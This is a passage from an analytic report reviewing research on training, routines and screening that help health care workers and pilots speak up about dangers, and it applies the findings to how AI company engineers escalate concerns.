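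In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment, but used Valium, which nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to one another. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* explains that nurses who knew what an overdose would do could justify refusing more easily. It also treats the different result as a sign that Hofling's finding is unreliable. That seems too harsh, because Rank and Jacobson changed the conditions on purpose. Together, the two experiments suggest that nurses find it much easier to refuse a bad order when they understand the danger and can check with a colleague. They cannot show which change mattered more, and American nurses may also have become more assertive in the decade between them.

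This comparison supports the views that stress the workplace and rules more than the view that stresses character, because nobody had trained the nurses in the second experiment to be brave. An AI company could provide similar conditions fairly cheaply by making sure engineers know what a system can do and have somebody to ask before they carry out a strange request.

### Fifty minutes of training for anesthesiologists

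An early training trial looked promising. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anesthesiologists through two simulated operations, with about half an hour of discussion and teaching in between. The trainees learned the *two-challenge rule*, which comes from aviation. A person who sees something worrying first asks about it out of curiosity. If they get no response, they say plainly that they are concerned, and if that fails too, they go to someone with more authority. The trainees also learned to both say what they had seen and ask about the other person's thinking. An anesthesiologist might say, "Her oxygen is dropping and I'm worried about the delay. What are you planning to do next?"

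After the teaching, trainees used this kind of language in 72 percent of their opportunities to challenge a senior anesthesiologist, up from 16 percent before. With surgeons, the figure rose from 29 to 67 percent. Their challenges to nurses did not improve.

The trial had no comparison group, and the second operation came straight after the lesson. The trainees also knew what the exercise was for. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, which covers attempts to improve speaking up in health care, notes that Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants to expect chances to practice and had therefore expected much higher scores. The result shows that doctors can use a new phrasing just after learning it, when they know someone is listening for it.

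*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a stricter test by Daniel Raemer and colleagues, including Pian-Smith. Between 2008 and 2011, during a mandatory course on managing crises, they randomly assigned 71 fully qualified anesthesiologists to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before a simulated operation (35 people) or after it (36). According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop explained why speaking up matters, taught conversational techniques and a set procedure, and included role-play. The comparison group spent the time before the operation learning about CPR.

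During the operation, each anesthesiologist had three reasons to object: the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone when she should not have, and, after air entered the patient's bloodstream, a fellow anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment. Researchers who studied the videos found that neither group spoke up often or well, with no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three events.

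The trial by Raemer and colleagues was too small to fully support their conclusion that education alone was ineffective. If half of each group had spoken up, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 23 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a useful gain of 15 points. The workshop may have helped a little, but it almost certainly did not produce a jump as large as the one in the 2009 trial, which would have been hard to miss.

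The doctors' own explanations suggest that hierarchy was only part of the difficulty. The obstacle they mentioned most was uncertainty about the issue, which a script for challenging people does not remove. They also mentioned stereotypes about others on the team, how well they knew the person they would be challenging, respect for that person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. Knowing the person was also among the five most common aids to speaking up, so it can apparently help or hinder. The other aids were realizing that they had a speaking-up problem, having a procedure to follow, being certain about the consequences of speaking up, and getting a second opinion or help. The last of these fits the Valium experiment well.

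These were senior doctors. The surgeon was not their boss, and the doctor who gave the wrong order was a peer. A junior engineer who challenges a research director has more to lose than they did.

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) placed residents in a simulated emergency under a senior anesthesiologist who made incorrect decisions. The senior followed either a more hierarchical or a more inclusive script, and the residents' willingness to challenge the decisions did not differ significantly between the two. This counts against the simplest form of the workplace view, in which a leader only has to sound approachable. It counts less against Hafferty and Franks, who would expect residents to be influenced by years of experience with other seniors.

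### Feeling able to object, and objecting

Most evaluations of such training measure how people feel about it. In one hospital program (Johnson and Kimsey, 2012), 809 staff attended a three-hour session, and 78 percent believed afterwards that they were better able to question people with more authority. Their confidence may not predict what they would do, since most of Hofling's 33 nurses and students were confident too.

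Paul O'Connor and colleagues measured attitudes and behavior in a 2013 study of 110 interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. The interns took a 90-minute class in which filmed senior doctors described difficult situations from their own time as interns and what they could have done better. The interns liked the class and learned its content. They felt more positive about speaking up to seniors than before, but not significantly more positive than interns who had not taken the class. The researchers then tested 50 trained and 35 untrained interns in staged situations with actors, and the training had no significant effect on what they did.

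*Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022) classified 21 studies using the Kirkpatrick model, a standard scheme for evaluating training. The model has four levels: whether trainees liked the training, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organization gets better results. All 21 studies measured learning, but only two measured behavior and only one measured organizational results. None measured patient outcomes.

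A more recent meta-analysis, *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023), is more encouraging. It covered 11 studies of training for nurses and nursing students and could combine the results of nine, with 804 participants. Trained nurses did better than untrained ones on measures of speaking up about medical errors, with an effect size of 0.58. Across studies that tested nurses before and after training, they spoke up on 38 percent of occasions before it and 78 percent after.

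The two reviews probably define behavior differently, which would explain why one found hardly any research on it and the other found a medium effect. In the Kirkpatrick model, behavior means what people do once they are back at work, so a nurse who challenges an actor at the end of a course has shown only learning. The effect in the meta-analysis is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14, which would hardly be noticeable on a ward, to 1.03, which would be very large. Together with the trial by Raemer and colleagues, the meta-analysis suggests that training can improve performance in an exercise, particularly when the training lasts long enough and uses several teaching methods, but whether the improvement carries over to the ward is mostly unknown.

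Reporting an error in writing differs from contradicting someone face to face, and is closer to what the Philadelphia incident required. Monshi, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Educational Interventions Affecting Medication Error Reporting by Healthcare Professionals*, reviewed training for hospital staff and found that reporting rates improved after it. Education combined with other measures did better than education alone. A rise in reports can mean more candor or more errors, but it is at least a measure of what people do at work.

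This evidence doesn't prove that changing the workplace is a better use of effort than training. Jones (2021) reviewed 34 studies of workplace strategies for getting health care employees to speak up, and most of those studies also had inconclusive results.

### Students who did not see the mistake

A Canadian trial shows that researchers can easily mistake inattention for deference. In 2022, two colleges in Alberta taught their respiratory therapy students to challenge authority with three escalating phrases: "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable," and "this is a safety issue." *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* reports that about half the students, chosen at random, also practiced with a computer simulation, which they could finish only by using the phrases to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly.

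About two weeks later, each student walked in on an anesthesiologist who was making a third attempt to put a breathing tube into a patient who was getting worse. The anesthesiologist, an actor, ignored the first challenge and answered the second by saying the responsibility was his. To succeed, a student had to object clearly three times. Of the 23 students who had used the computer simulation, 18 succeeded (78 percent), compared with 19 of the 27 who had not (70 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

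The difference between the colleges was much larger. At one, 19 of 20 students succeeded, and at the other, 18 of 30 did. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the first college championed speaking up and practiced it with students from the start of the program. They found nobody like that at the second. The Cruesses would predict this result, since students at the first college had spent months with a respected professional who treated challenging a doctor as part of the job. But the study covered only two colleges, which must have differed in other ways, and the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the result. They describe the evidence about the instructor as anecdotal.

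Several months later, 34 of the students took part in a second exercise. A doctor inserting a line into a patient's artery broke sterile procedure three times, each time more obviously. He wore unsterile gloves, put the line down on an unsterile pad, and finally dropped it in a garbage can, took it out and carried on. Nineteen students (56 percent) challenged him successfully. Only three used any of the phrases they had learned.

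Many of the students who kept quiet had not noticed anything wrong. On the videos, some of them seemed to be looking straight at the doctor as he acted, but they were busy with the ventilator, their assigned task. Afterwards, almost all of them could explain why the doctor's actions were dangerous, but they insisted that they had not seen them. An observer might have mistaken their silence for timidity.

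Success in the first exercise barely predicted success in the second, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to select people for their willingness to speak up. Of the 25 students who had succeeded in the first exercise and came back for the second, 16 (64 percent) succeeded again, compared with 56 percent of everyone who took part. This fits Doris's view, though two exercises with so few students are a weak test of it.

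Observers can also undercount objections when people raise them indirectly. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician secretly followed a script with five deliberate errors or lapses of professionalism in each of 13 simulations. The junior doctors, midwives and nurses mostly challenged the errors indirectly. For instance, a midwife might ask whether the obstetrician would like the other instrument, without saying that the first was wrong. A trial that counts only blunt objections would record her as silent, even if her question protected the patient. But hints are risky because they are easy to miss, as airline crews have found.

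### Cockpits and crew resource management

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain worked on a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither got the captain to see how urgent the problem was. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators blamed the captain for failing to respond to the crew's remarks and the other two for failing to get their concern across.

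United Airlines introduced one of the first full programs of *crew resource management* in 1981, after participants in a NASA workshop identified poor teamwork as a common factor in accidents. These programs teach crews to share information, divide up work and question decisions. Captains also attend, and learn to invite questions. Crews practice together in a flight simulator and repeat the training throughout their careers. This training is much more demanding than a 50-minute workshop, and regulators in many countries eventually made it compulsory.

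Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations of aircrew training in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it, and behaved better as teams in simulators or on flights, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. Their 2006 review of 28 further studies found more mixed results for learning and behavior. In 2008 another group, led by Paul O'Connor, pooled 16 studies and calculated large average effects on attitudes and behavior. Aviation is therefore the best example of training that changes how people act toward a superior, at least when someone is observing them.

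The effect of training on accidents is hard to establish because accidents are so rare. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights would expect five in a decade. If training halved the risk, it would expect two or three. But an airline whose training did nothing would still have two or fewer about one time in eight, by luck. Combining data from many airlines would reduce the role of luck, but cockpits also got better instruments and ground-collision warnings over the same decades, which could also explain a fall in accidents.

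Airlines changed their procedures too. Crews now hold briefings before takeoff and landing, read checklists aloud, and make standard callouts when speed or height is wrong. A first officer who calls out an incorrect speed is doing what the manual requires, and the captain has no reason to take it personally. The training and the procedures each make the other more useful, so it is hard for researchers to measure the effect of the training alone.

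### Surgical teams at the Veterans Health Administration

The strongest evidence that such a program can save lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its program borrowed from crew resource management and began with two months of planning with each hospital. Surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses then stopped operating for a day to train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Coaches followed up by phone every quarter for a year.

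In their 2010 paper *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Julia Neily and colleagues evaluated the program using records of 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

| | Trained hospitals | Hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hospitals | 74 | 34 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations per year, at the start | 17 | 15 |
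| Deaths per 1,000 operations per year, at the end | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in mortality | 18 percent | 7 percent |

Mortality fell at both the trained and untrained hospitals, but only the fall at the trained hospitals was too large to attribute to chance. When Neily and colleagues matched trained hospitals with similar untrained ones, mortality fell about 50 percent more in the trained group. Each additional quarter in the program was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, as one would expect if the program worked.

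Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the program, and the two groups finished with the same death rate. The trained hospitals had started out worse and caught up, perhaps because of the program. But a hospital with an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year anyway, and one with a high death rate has more problems that are easy to fix. Hospitals that trained early may also have had more enthusiastic managers, who were making other improvements at the same time. Matching can correct only for differences in the records, which seldom capture a manager's enthusiasm. The study is good evidence that the program helped, but weaker evidence of how much.

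### A changed person or a changed routine

Even if the VHA program caused the whole improvement, the death rates cannot show what it changed about the staff. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient is allergic to an antibiotic the surgeon plans to use. Before the program, she would have had to interrupt him, and she might have kept quiet. Now the surgeon holds a briefing and asks for concerns, so she mentions it. She may have become braver, or she may be as timid as before and have spoken only because he asked. If the checklist has a line for allergies, the team might have caught the problem even with a different nurse who had never taken the training. The patient survives in every case, so the death rate is the same.

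A study could separate these explanations by giving some hospitals only the training, some only the briefings, some both and some neither. Neily and colleagues could not do this, because every trained hospital got the whole package. Researchers could also follow trained nurses who move to hospitals that don't hold briefings and see whether they still interrupt surgeons, which would show that the training changed them.

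Checklists introduced with less training give a rough idea of what a routine can do by itself. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of operations when eight hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Those hospitals had volunteered, and a research team helped them introduce it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, when hospitals throughout Ontario adopted checklists under pressure from the provincial government. Some critics suspected that many Ontario teams had ticked the boxes without really talking. If so, a routine works only if people take it seriously, and the VHA's day of training may have mattered mostly because it persuaded them to. That is a guess, since the hospitals in these studies differed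 in many other ways.

Changed routines seem to make people feel freer to speak. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* describes a structured briefing that surgeons held in the middle of operations. Technicians, anesthesia staff and circulating nurses said they found it easier to speak up once the briefings began. Surgical residents did not, though their ratings were already high. Anesthesia staff and circulating nurses also found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when a warning is most likely to matter. The researchers compared ratings of how people felt before and after the change, without a control group.

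Some hospitals have focused on making escalation simpler. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* argues that training in communication skills is not enough and describes a chart to help nursing staff escalate a concern. The evidence comes from a voluntary survey, and the evaluators warn that some staff may hesitate even where a hospital firmly opposes retaliation. *Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025) reports concerns that surgery, like medical education, relies too much on changing individuals.

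An AI company might reasonably not care which explanation is right. If leads hear about more problems because they must ask every engineer for a reason to delay a launch, the company is safer whether or not the engineers have changed. But a briefing only helps when someone schedules one. An engineer who finds a false police tip in a log has not been asked for concerns, and a team that is behind schedule may cancel the briefing.

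## Whether professionalism assessments predict later conduct

Even a well-run workplace sometimes depends on one person speaking up without being asked, and an employer would like to know in advance who will do it. Medical schools have tried to judge their trainees' conduct with written records, observers' ratings and tests, and researchers have compared some of these with the trainees' later conduct. Students with a record of bad behavior in medical school are more likely to be disciplined later as doctors, but most of them never are, and most doctors who are disciplined had no such record.

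### The student files of disciplined doctors

State medical boards discipline American doctors, with penalties ranging from a public reprimand to the loss of a license. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005) examined whether disciplined doctors had already stood out as students. They found 235 graduates of three medical schools (Michigan, Jefferson, and the University of California, San Francisco) whom the boards of 40 states had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They compared them with 469 graduates of the same schools, from about the same years, who had no disciplinary record.

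Researchers searched the student files for negative comments about conduct without knowing which group each doctor was in. The comments came from admission interviews, course evaluations and deans' letters recommending students for residency. At least two investigators rated each file on a five-step scale from "none" to "extreme," and the top three steps counted as unprofessional behavior. Teachers had written the comments before the students graduated, so hindsight could not have influenced what they wrote.

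The files showed unprofessional behavior for 39.1 percent of the disciplined doctors, about twice the 19.2 percent share among the others, although the paper describes the disciplined doctors as three times as likely to have behaved unprofessionally when they were students. After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, the odds ratio was 3.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 4.8. Low admission scores and failed courses in the first two years also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

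Severe irresponsibility, such as attending clinic unreliably or failing to follow up on a patient's care, had the largest odds ratio for later discipline, at 8.5. But only 20 disciplined doctors and 4 of the others were in this category, so the confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 40.1, and the true association could be fairly modest or very large. The researchers also examined eight types of behavior, and the largest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. Irresponsibility counted as severe if software found at least three words or phrases associated with it in a student's file. With only one or two, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.0, so an isolated complaint apparently had little association with later discipline.

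Papadakis had led a smaller pilot study, *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (2004), on San Francisco graduates whom California's board had disciplined. It found negative comments in the files of 38 percent of 68 disciplined doctors and 19 percent of 196 others, with an odds ratio of 2.15. The result held up in the 2005 study, which tested it on new cases by leaving out the doctors disciplined in California.

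Conduct in a teaching hospital predicted trouble years later in other workplaces, so some lasting difference between people probably explains part of the link. That counts against the strongest form of situationism. But a bad record may itself have contributed to the later trouble. Residency programs read the deans' letters, and a student with a bad one may have ended up in a worse program with worse supervision.

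For an AI company, the larger problem is that the boards' disciplinary records can miss a failure to speak up. The 740 violations in the 2005 study included drug and alcohol use, crimes, negligence, sexual misconduct and fraudulent billing. The paper's list has no category for keeping quiet about a colleague's mistake, so a doctor who never contradicted a dangerous surgeon could have a clean record.

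Some of the comments may have counted against students who spoke up. Papadakis and colleagues treated argumentativeness and a failure to accept constructive criticism as signs that a student had little capacity for self-improvement. A supervisor might call a student argumentative for questioning a dose twice, though many students described that way are no doubt difficult. An AI company that kept similar files on its engineers could end up flagging the people most willing to object.

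### Most flagged students never face discipline

A hiring manager or a dean needs to know how likely a person with a bad record is to cause trouble. Calculating that from the odds ratio also requires the *base rate*, which is how common the trouble is among everyone. The table applies the percentages from the 2005 study to 10,000 physicians. "Flagged" physicians are those with unprofessional behavior in their student files. The first column uses the national discipline rate given in the paper, and the second uses an assumed rate of 5 percent over a whole career.

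| Of 10,000 physicians | 0.3 percent disciplined | 5 percent disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined | 30 | 500 |
| Disciplined and flagged as students | 12 | 196 |
| Disciplined but never flagged | 18 | 304 |
| Flagged but not disciplined | 1,914 | 1,824 |
| Share of flagged students later disciplined | 0.6 percent | 10 percent |

At either rate, 61 percent of the disciplined doctors had no flag. The number of false alarms barely changes between the columns, because nearly all the doctors were never disciplined, and a fifth of those doctors had a flag.

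The 5 percent column is probably fairer, because the national figure is evidently an annual rate and a career lasts decades. According to the 2004 pilot, California disciplined about 350 of its 105,000 physicians each year, the same 0.3 percent as the national figure. The 5 percent figure is not a measurement, but it is plausible. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* cites a British region where 6 percent of senior doctors were referred over five years because of questions about their fitness to work, though many referrals turn out to be minor.

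Norman (2015), in *Identifying the bad apples*, used the same reasoning to criticize the Papadakis studies and credited it to a 2007 paper by Colliver and colleagues. The pilot covered about 6,330 graduates, of whom 70 had been disciplined. A school that refused to graduate every student with a documented concern would have stopped about 27 of the 70, along with 1,190 students who never appeared before the board. The board disciplined only 2.2 percent of the students such a school would have rejected.

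Even a much better test would not solve the problem. Norman also examined scores on a personality questionnaire that some of the San Francisco students had taken when they applied. The disciplined doctors had scored about 2.1 standard deviations lower than the comparison group, and researchers call a gap of 0.8 large. Only 19 disciplined doctors and 26 doctors in the comparison group had scores, so the real gap may be smaller. A cutoff that excluded half of the 70 disciplined doctors would also have excluded about 125 good applicants. A cutoff that excluded 90 percent of the disciplined doctors would have excluded about 1,315 good applicants, and 95 percent of the people rejected would have had no trouble in practice.

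Norman concludes that no adequate diagnostic test for such a rare problem will ever exist. This is a convincing reason not to expel students, but a less convincing reason for an employer to ignore the information, because an employer may care more about the staff's overall conduct than about judging each person correctly.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an AI company and 50 of them would someday conceal a serious result. A screening test as accurate as the student files would flag 20 of the 50 and wrongly flag 182 of the other 950. Rejecting everyone it flagged would reduce the share of concealers in the applicant pool from 5 percent to about 3.8 percent, a fall of roughly a quarter. In a similar calculation, Papadakis and colleagues attributed 26 percent of disciplinary actions to unprofessional behavior in medical school, or to whatever caused that behavior.

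Whether an improvement of a quarter is worth having depends on who loses by it. Norman estimated that refusing to graduate 100 flagged students would waste about $40 million in education, at $400,000 for each of the 98 who would have been satisfactory doctors. A company with ten good applicants for every post would lose almost nothing by rejecting a fifth of them. The people harmed would be the 182 honest applicants it turned away, nine for every concealer. Some companies might accept that if one concealed result could cause a disaster. But 30 concealers would remain in the pool, so the company could not relax any of its other precautions. The example also assumes that a flag can predict concealment by AI researchers, which nobody has shown.

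Schools can also use flags to help students improve. At UCSF, a student who gets a poor professionalism rating in a course works with the school to correct the problem, and only a repeated pattern leads to probation. A student flagged by mistake then faces a few awkward meetings rather than the loss of a career. The researchers who ran the pilot thought the risk to a wrongly identified student was low unless people came to see them as a "problem student." They did not test whether the extra help prevented later discipline. In a UCSF press release (2005), Papadakis cautioned that a retrospective study does not predict how current students will behave.

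### Following trainees forward

Later researchers have followed medical students who had professionalism lapses to see what happened next. Krupat, Dienstag and Padrino (2020), in *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency*, studied graduates who had gone before their school's review board over professionalism. As residents, they were more likely than matched graduates to face a disciplinary review or need remediation or counseling. Once in practice, they were more likely to be sued or sanctioned. These outcomes are more common than punishment by a state board and closer to the everyday conduct an employer cares about. But a residency director who knows about an earlier lapse may watch that resident more closely and so find more to correct.

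In *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training*, Papadakis and other colleagues studied ratings of residents. According to HealthDay, a low professionalism rating raised the risk of later discipline (hazard ratio 1.7), and a high rating lowered it (0.7). A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups, so 1.7 means that discipline came at 1.7 times the rate. The finding about high ratings is useful because student files mostly record bad behavior and contain little about who is unusually trustworthy. Certification exam scores also predicted discipline.

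In *Promotions committees*, Sally Santen studied the committee that decides whether students at one medical school may advance. The committee had never identified or sanctioned most of the graduates whom state boards later disciplined, and a number of the students it did sanction had no later trouble. It acted mainly because of poor academic performance. These results resemble the base-rate example, but they come from a real committee's decisions.

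*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked sanctions by Britain's medical regulator to poor results in postgraduate exams. Norman cites a Canadian study in which doctors in the bottom quarter on communication in a practical exam had 1.43 times the risk of a complaint about how they communicate. The risk was nearly as high, at 1.34 times, for doctors in the bottom quarter on a written exam.

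Conscientiousness could explain much of this. *Evaluating professionalism in medical undergraduates using selected response questions* suggests that conscientious trainees may do better in assessments and also get better professionalism ratings. If so, an AI company that already reviews the quality of an engineer's work may have much of the information that a conduct rating would add. But careful work is poor evidence of candor or of willingness to escalate concerns, because an engineer can check every line of code and still never contradict a team lead.

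*Predictors of fitness to practise declarations in UK medical undergraduates* (Paton, Tiffin and colleagues, 2018) examined 14,379 students who had to declare any convictions, penalties or disciplinary action before they could register as doctors. Some of the students had also completed personality questionnaires when they applied to medical school. The questionnaires predicted declared misconduct so weakly that Paton and colleagues saw little benefit in using them for selection. The study's weakness is that students reported their own misconduct. Schools had an opportunity to review the forms, but a student who hid misconduct could still look better than one who declared it.

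### Seventy-four ways to measure professionalism

Schools can rate every student's professionalism without waiting for misconduct, and many forms exist for doing so. Very few researchers have checked whether the ratings predict anything.

Veloski, Fields and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring professionalism*, found 134 studies published between 1982 and 2002. In 65 of them, people filled in a questionnaire about themselves and nobody independently observed their behavior. Forty-three studies gave evidence that a measure agreed with another taken at about the same time (concurrent validity). Only 16 gave evidence that a measure predicted later outcomes (predictive validity), which is the evidence an employer would find useful.

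Twelve years later, *Assessing medical professionalism* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 80 studies of 74 instruments and recommended three. Two are questionnaires in which nurses or nursing students rate themselves. In the third, medical students rate their teachers as role models. All three did well mainly on internal properties, such as whether answers to related questions agree. A questionnaire can pass that test and still be unrelated to conduct, since someone who exaggerates their honesty in one answer will probably do so in the next. Only two of the 80 studies followed people over time. Very few of the instruments were good enough to support decisions about promotion or certification.

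Observers' ratings avoid the problem of people grading themselves. Kwan, Png and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of the Quality and Utility of Observer-Based Instruments*, found ten instruments that had been used to rate medical trainees in real clinical settings. The reviewers did not assess whether the instruments' ratings agreed with a trusted outside standard, because no such standard exists. They thought the best instrument was the Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise, or P-MEX, which Richard and Sylvia Cruess helped develop at McGill. But they suggested using it only to give trainees feedback, and wanted more evidence before anyone used it to pass or fail them.

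The P-MEX is the most relevant of these instruments to AI research, because it includes behavior that an engineering manager could observe. A rater watches a trainee with a patient and scores 24 items from 1 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("above expectations"). The items include whether the trainee admitted errors or omissions and whether the trainee spoke up for a patient or family. Taşçı, Akdeniz and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation of the professionalism mini-evaluation exercise instrument into Turkish*, tried it on 58 residents at a hospital in Istanbul. Twenty-four doctors and nurses completed 696 forms.

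Taşçı and colleagues calculated that a resident needs 18 observations for a dependable score, more than the 10 to 12 the McGill developers had estimated. If 18 observations give a reliability of 0.80, the target in the Turkish study, then by the formula for combining repeated acts a single observation has a reliability of only about 0.18. That is close to the 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found for children's honesty, and here too a long series of observations is far more informative than one. An AI company that wanted 18 observations of each engineer under pressure would need many observers or a long time to collect them.

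### How ratings go wrong

One reason for the poor results is that professionalism has no agreed definition. *Assessment of professionalism* (2019), by an international working group, reports ambiguity, confusion and sometimes controversy over the subject from the group's first meeting. The P-MEX combines admitting errors with punctuality, appearance and polite language, so a resident with good manners who hides mistakes could still get a respectable total. A single "responsibility" score at an AI company would have the same defect, and separate scores for caution, candor and escalation would be more informative.

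Raters may leave even the relevant items unmarked. In Istanbul, they marked speaking up for a patient or family as "not observed" or "not applicable" on 21 percent of forms, more often than any other item. An ordinary consultation seldom requires it. Escalation would be similarly rare at an AI company, where an engineer might work for a year without finding anything that needs reporting to a director. A rater who has to enter a number anyway would probably rely on a general impression.

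Raters also dislike giving bad marks. The average P-MEX score in Istanbul was 3.2 out of 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so most residents seemed to be slightly better than expected. They may have been, especially since they had volunteered. But averages ranged from 3.1 in gynecology and obstetrics to 3.5 in urology. Each clinic had its own raters, so we can't tell from the scores whether urology residents behaved more professionally or their raters were more lenient.

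Leniency has worse consequences when it lets an unsuitable student become a doctor. VCU News describes an article by Santen and others about medical schools that let students advance despite recurring behavioral or academic problems, which it calls rare but significant. Schools also differ greatly in how readily they punish students. *Impact of Medical Student Disciplinary Actions* (Mattes and Ferrari, 2022) surveyed deans at 33 American schools. The median school put 3.3 percent of its students on probation each year, but three put more than 10 percent. A clean record may therefore mean more from a strict school than from a lenient one.

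Because of this leniency, the 61 percent of disciplined doctors in the Papadakis results who had no flag probably include some whose teachers noticed a problem and decided not to write it down. If teachers had been franker, they might have flagged more of the students who were later disciplined, but also more who became good doctors, so it isn't clear that the predictions would have improved.

Shiphra Ginsburg and colleagues argued in *Context, Conflict, and Resolution* (2000) that assessors should look at what people do in particular situations instead of grading abstract traits, because lapses often occur when two values conflict. Suppose a patient asks a student for a test result that the senior doctor wants to deliver personally. The student would be lying if she said she didn't know, and disobeying the doctor if she revealed it. An assessor who only ticks "dishonest" or "disobedient"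 misses the problem she was trying to solve. A better assessor would ask what she had considered and whether she had looked for another option, such as fetching the doctor.

This is a good argument for collecting reasons as well as ratings, but reasons are easier to invent afterwards. Comparison is also harder, because two engineers seldom face the same conflict. The respiratory therapy students in Alberta all faced the same staged situations, but success in the first barely predicted success in the second.

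People who know they are being assessed can also behave better than usual. Questionnaires are the easiest to fake, since anyone applying for a job at an AI company can simply agree that safety matters. Good conduct is harder to fake for long under observation, but the Istanbul residents knew about the study, and their raters watched them for at least 20 minutes at a time, a period for which most people can stay punctual and respectful. A measure that can be faked is still useful if people who can recognize good conduct are also more likely to practice it. Researchers have studied the strength of that link most directly with tests of professional judgment.

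### Situational judgment tests

A *situational judgment test* describes a problem at work and asks the candidate to choose, rank or rate responses. An engineer might read that a team lead has dismissed a worrying log entry, then rank five options from dropping the matter to calling a regulator. Experts agree on the scoring beforehand. The format is cheap to administer, and it is harder to fake a good answer than on a question about one's values, because several options can sound responsible.

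Such tests predict performance in ordinary jobs to some extent. In a 2007 meta-analysis across many occupations, Michael McDaniel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 with job performance, or 0.26 after correcting for imperfect performance ratings. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in performance, which can still help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants. However, job performance covers much more than honesty or caution.

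*Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) compared the test scores of 705 medical students at Nottingham, in England, with their recorded lapses. The students had taken up to three tests each, and about 65 of them had at least one recorded lapse. The table gives odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation in the score. A ratio below 1 means that students with higher scores were less likely to have a lapse. The adjusted figures control for academic and cognitive performance.

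| Test | When students took it | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National admission test | On applying | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Nottingham's own test | End of second year | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| National job-allocation test | Near graduation | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Only Nottingham's own test had a statistically significant relationship with lapses both before and after adjustment. If a student with an average score had a 9 percent chance of a lapse, a student scoring one standard deviation higher would have about a 6 percent chance, and a student scoring one standard deviation lower about a 13 percent chance. The test is therefore about as useful as the old student files. A cutoff that wrongly flagged a fifth of the students without lapses would catch about 35 percent of the students with lapses, compared with 39 percent in the 2005 study by Papadakis and colleagues.

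Sahota and colleagues conclude that these tests are likely to work best during training, not for choosing applicants. That is sensible advice for a school that wants to find students who need help, but it is less secure as a finding about selection. The result for the admission test is compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the test may be useless or may be as good as Nottingham's. The comparison also favors the later tests, because the researchers counted lapses from any point in medical school. Most of the lapses that the job-allocation test appeared to predict had probably happened before students took it. Some students may have scored badly for the same reasons that they had misbehaved, which would link scores to lapses without showing that the test predicts later conduct.

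Most of the lapses were of a kind that matters less to an AI company. About 45 of the 65 students had a lapse in knowledge, skills and development, while only about five had one in colleagues, culture and safety, the category closest to speaking up. A test can therefore predict lapses overall without predicting the ones in that category.

It is also unclear what the tests measure. In *A Cross-sectional Study of Current Doctors' Performance*, working doctors took a modified version of the British admission test. They averaged 65.2 percent on its situational judgment section, compared with 63.6 percent for lay people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senior doctors did no better than doctors in training. These results suggest that the questions measure general tact or common sense more than they measure what people learn by being responsible for patients. This isn't necessarily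 a fault, since an admission test should not require medical experience.

Sahota and colleagues explain that asking what a person *should* do tends to measure knowledge, while asking what they *would* do tends to bring in attitudes. An applicant who wants the job has a reason to give the same answer to both. Even people with nothing to gain can be wrong about what they would do, as Hofling's team found when it asked nurses about the overdose. Knowing the right answer is probably necessary for good conduct, so a company could reasonably worry about an engineer who gets it wrong. It would learn much less from a right answer, partly because the question already identifies the problem.

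## What AI company staff have done with their concerns

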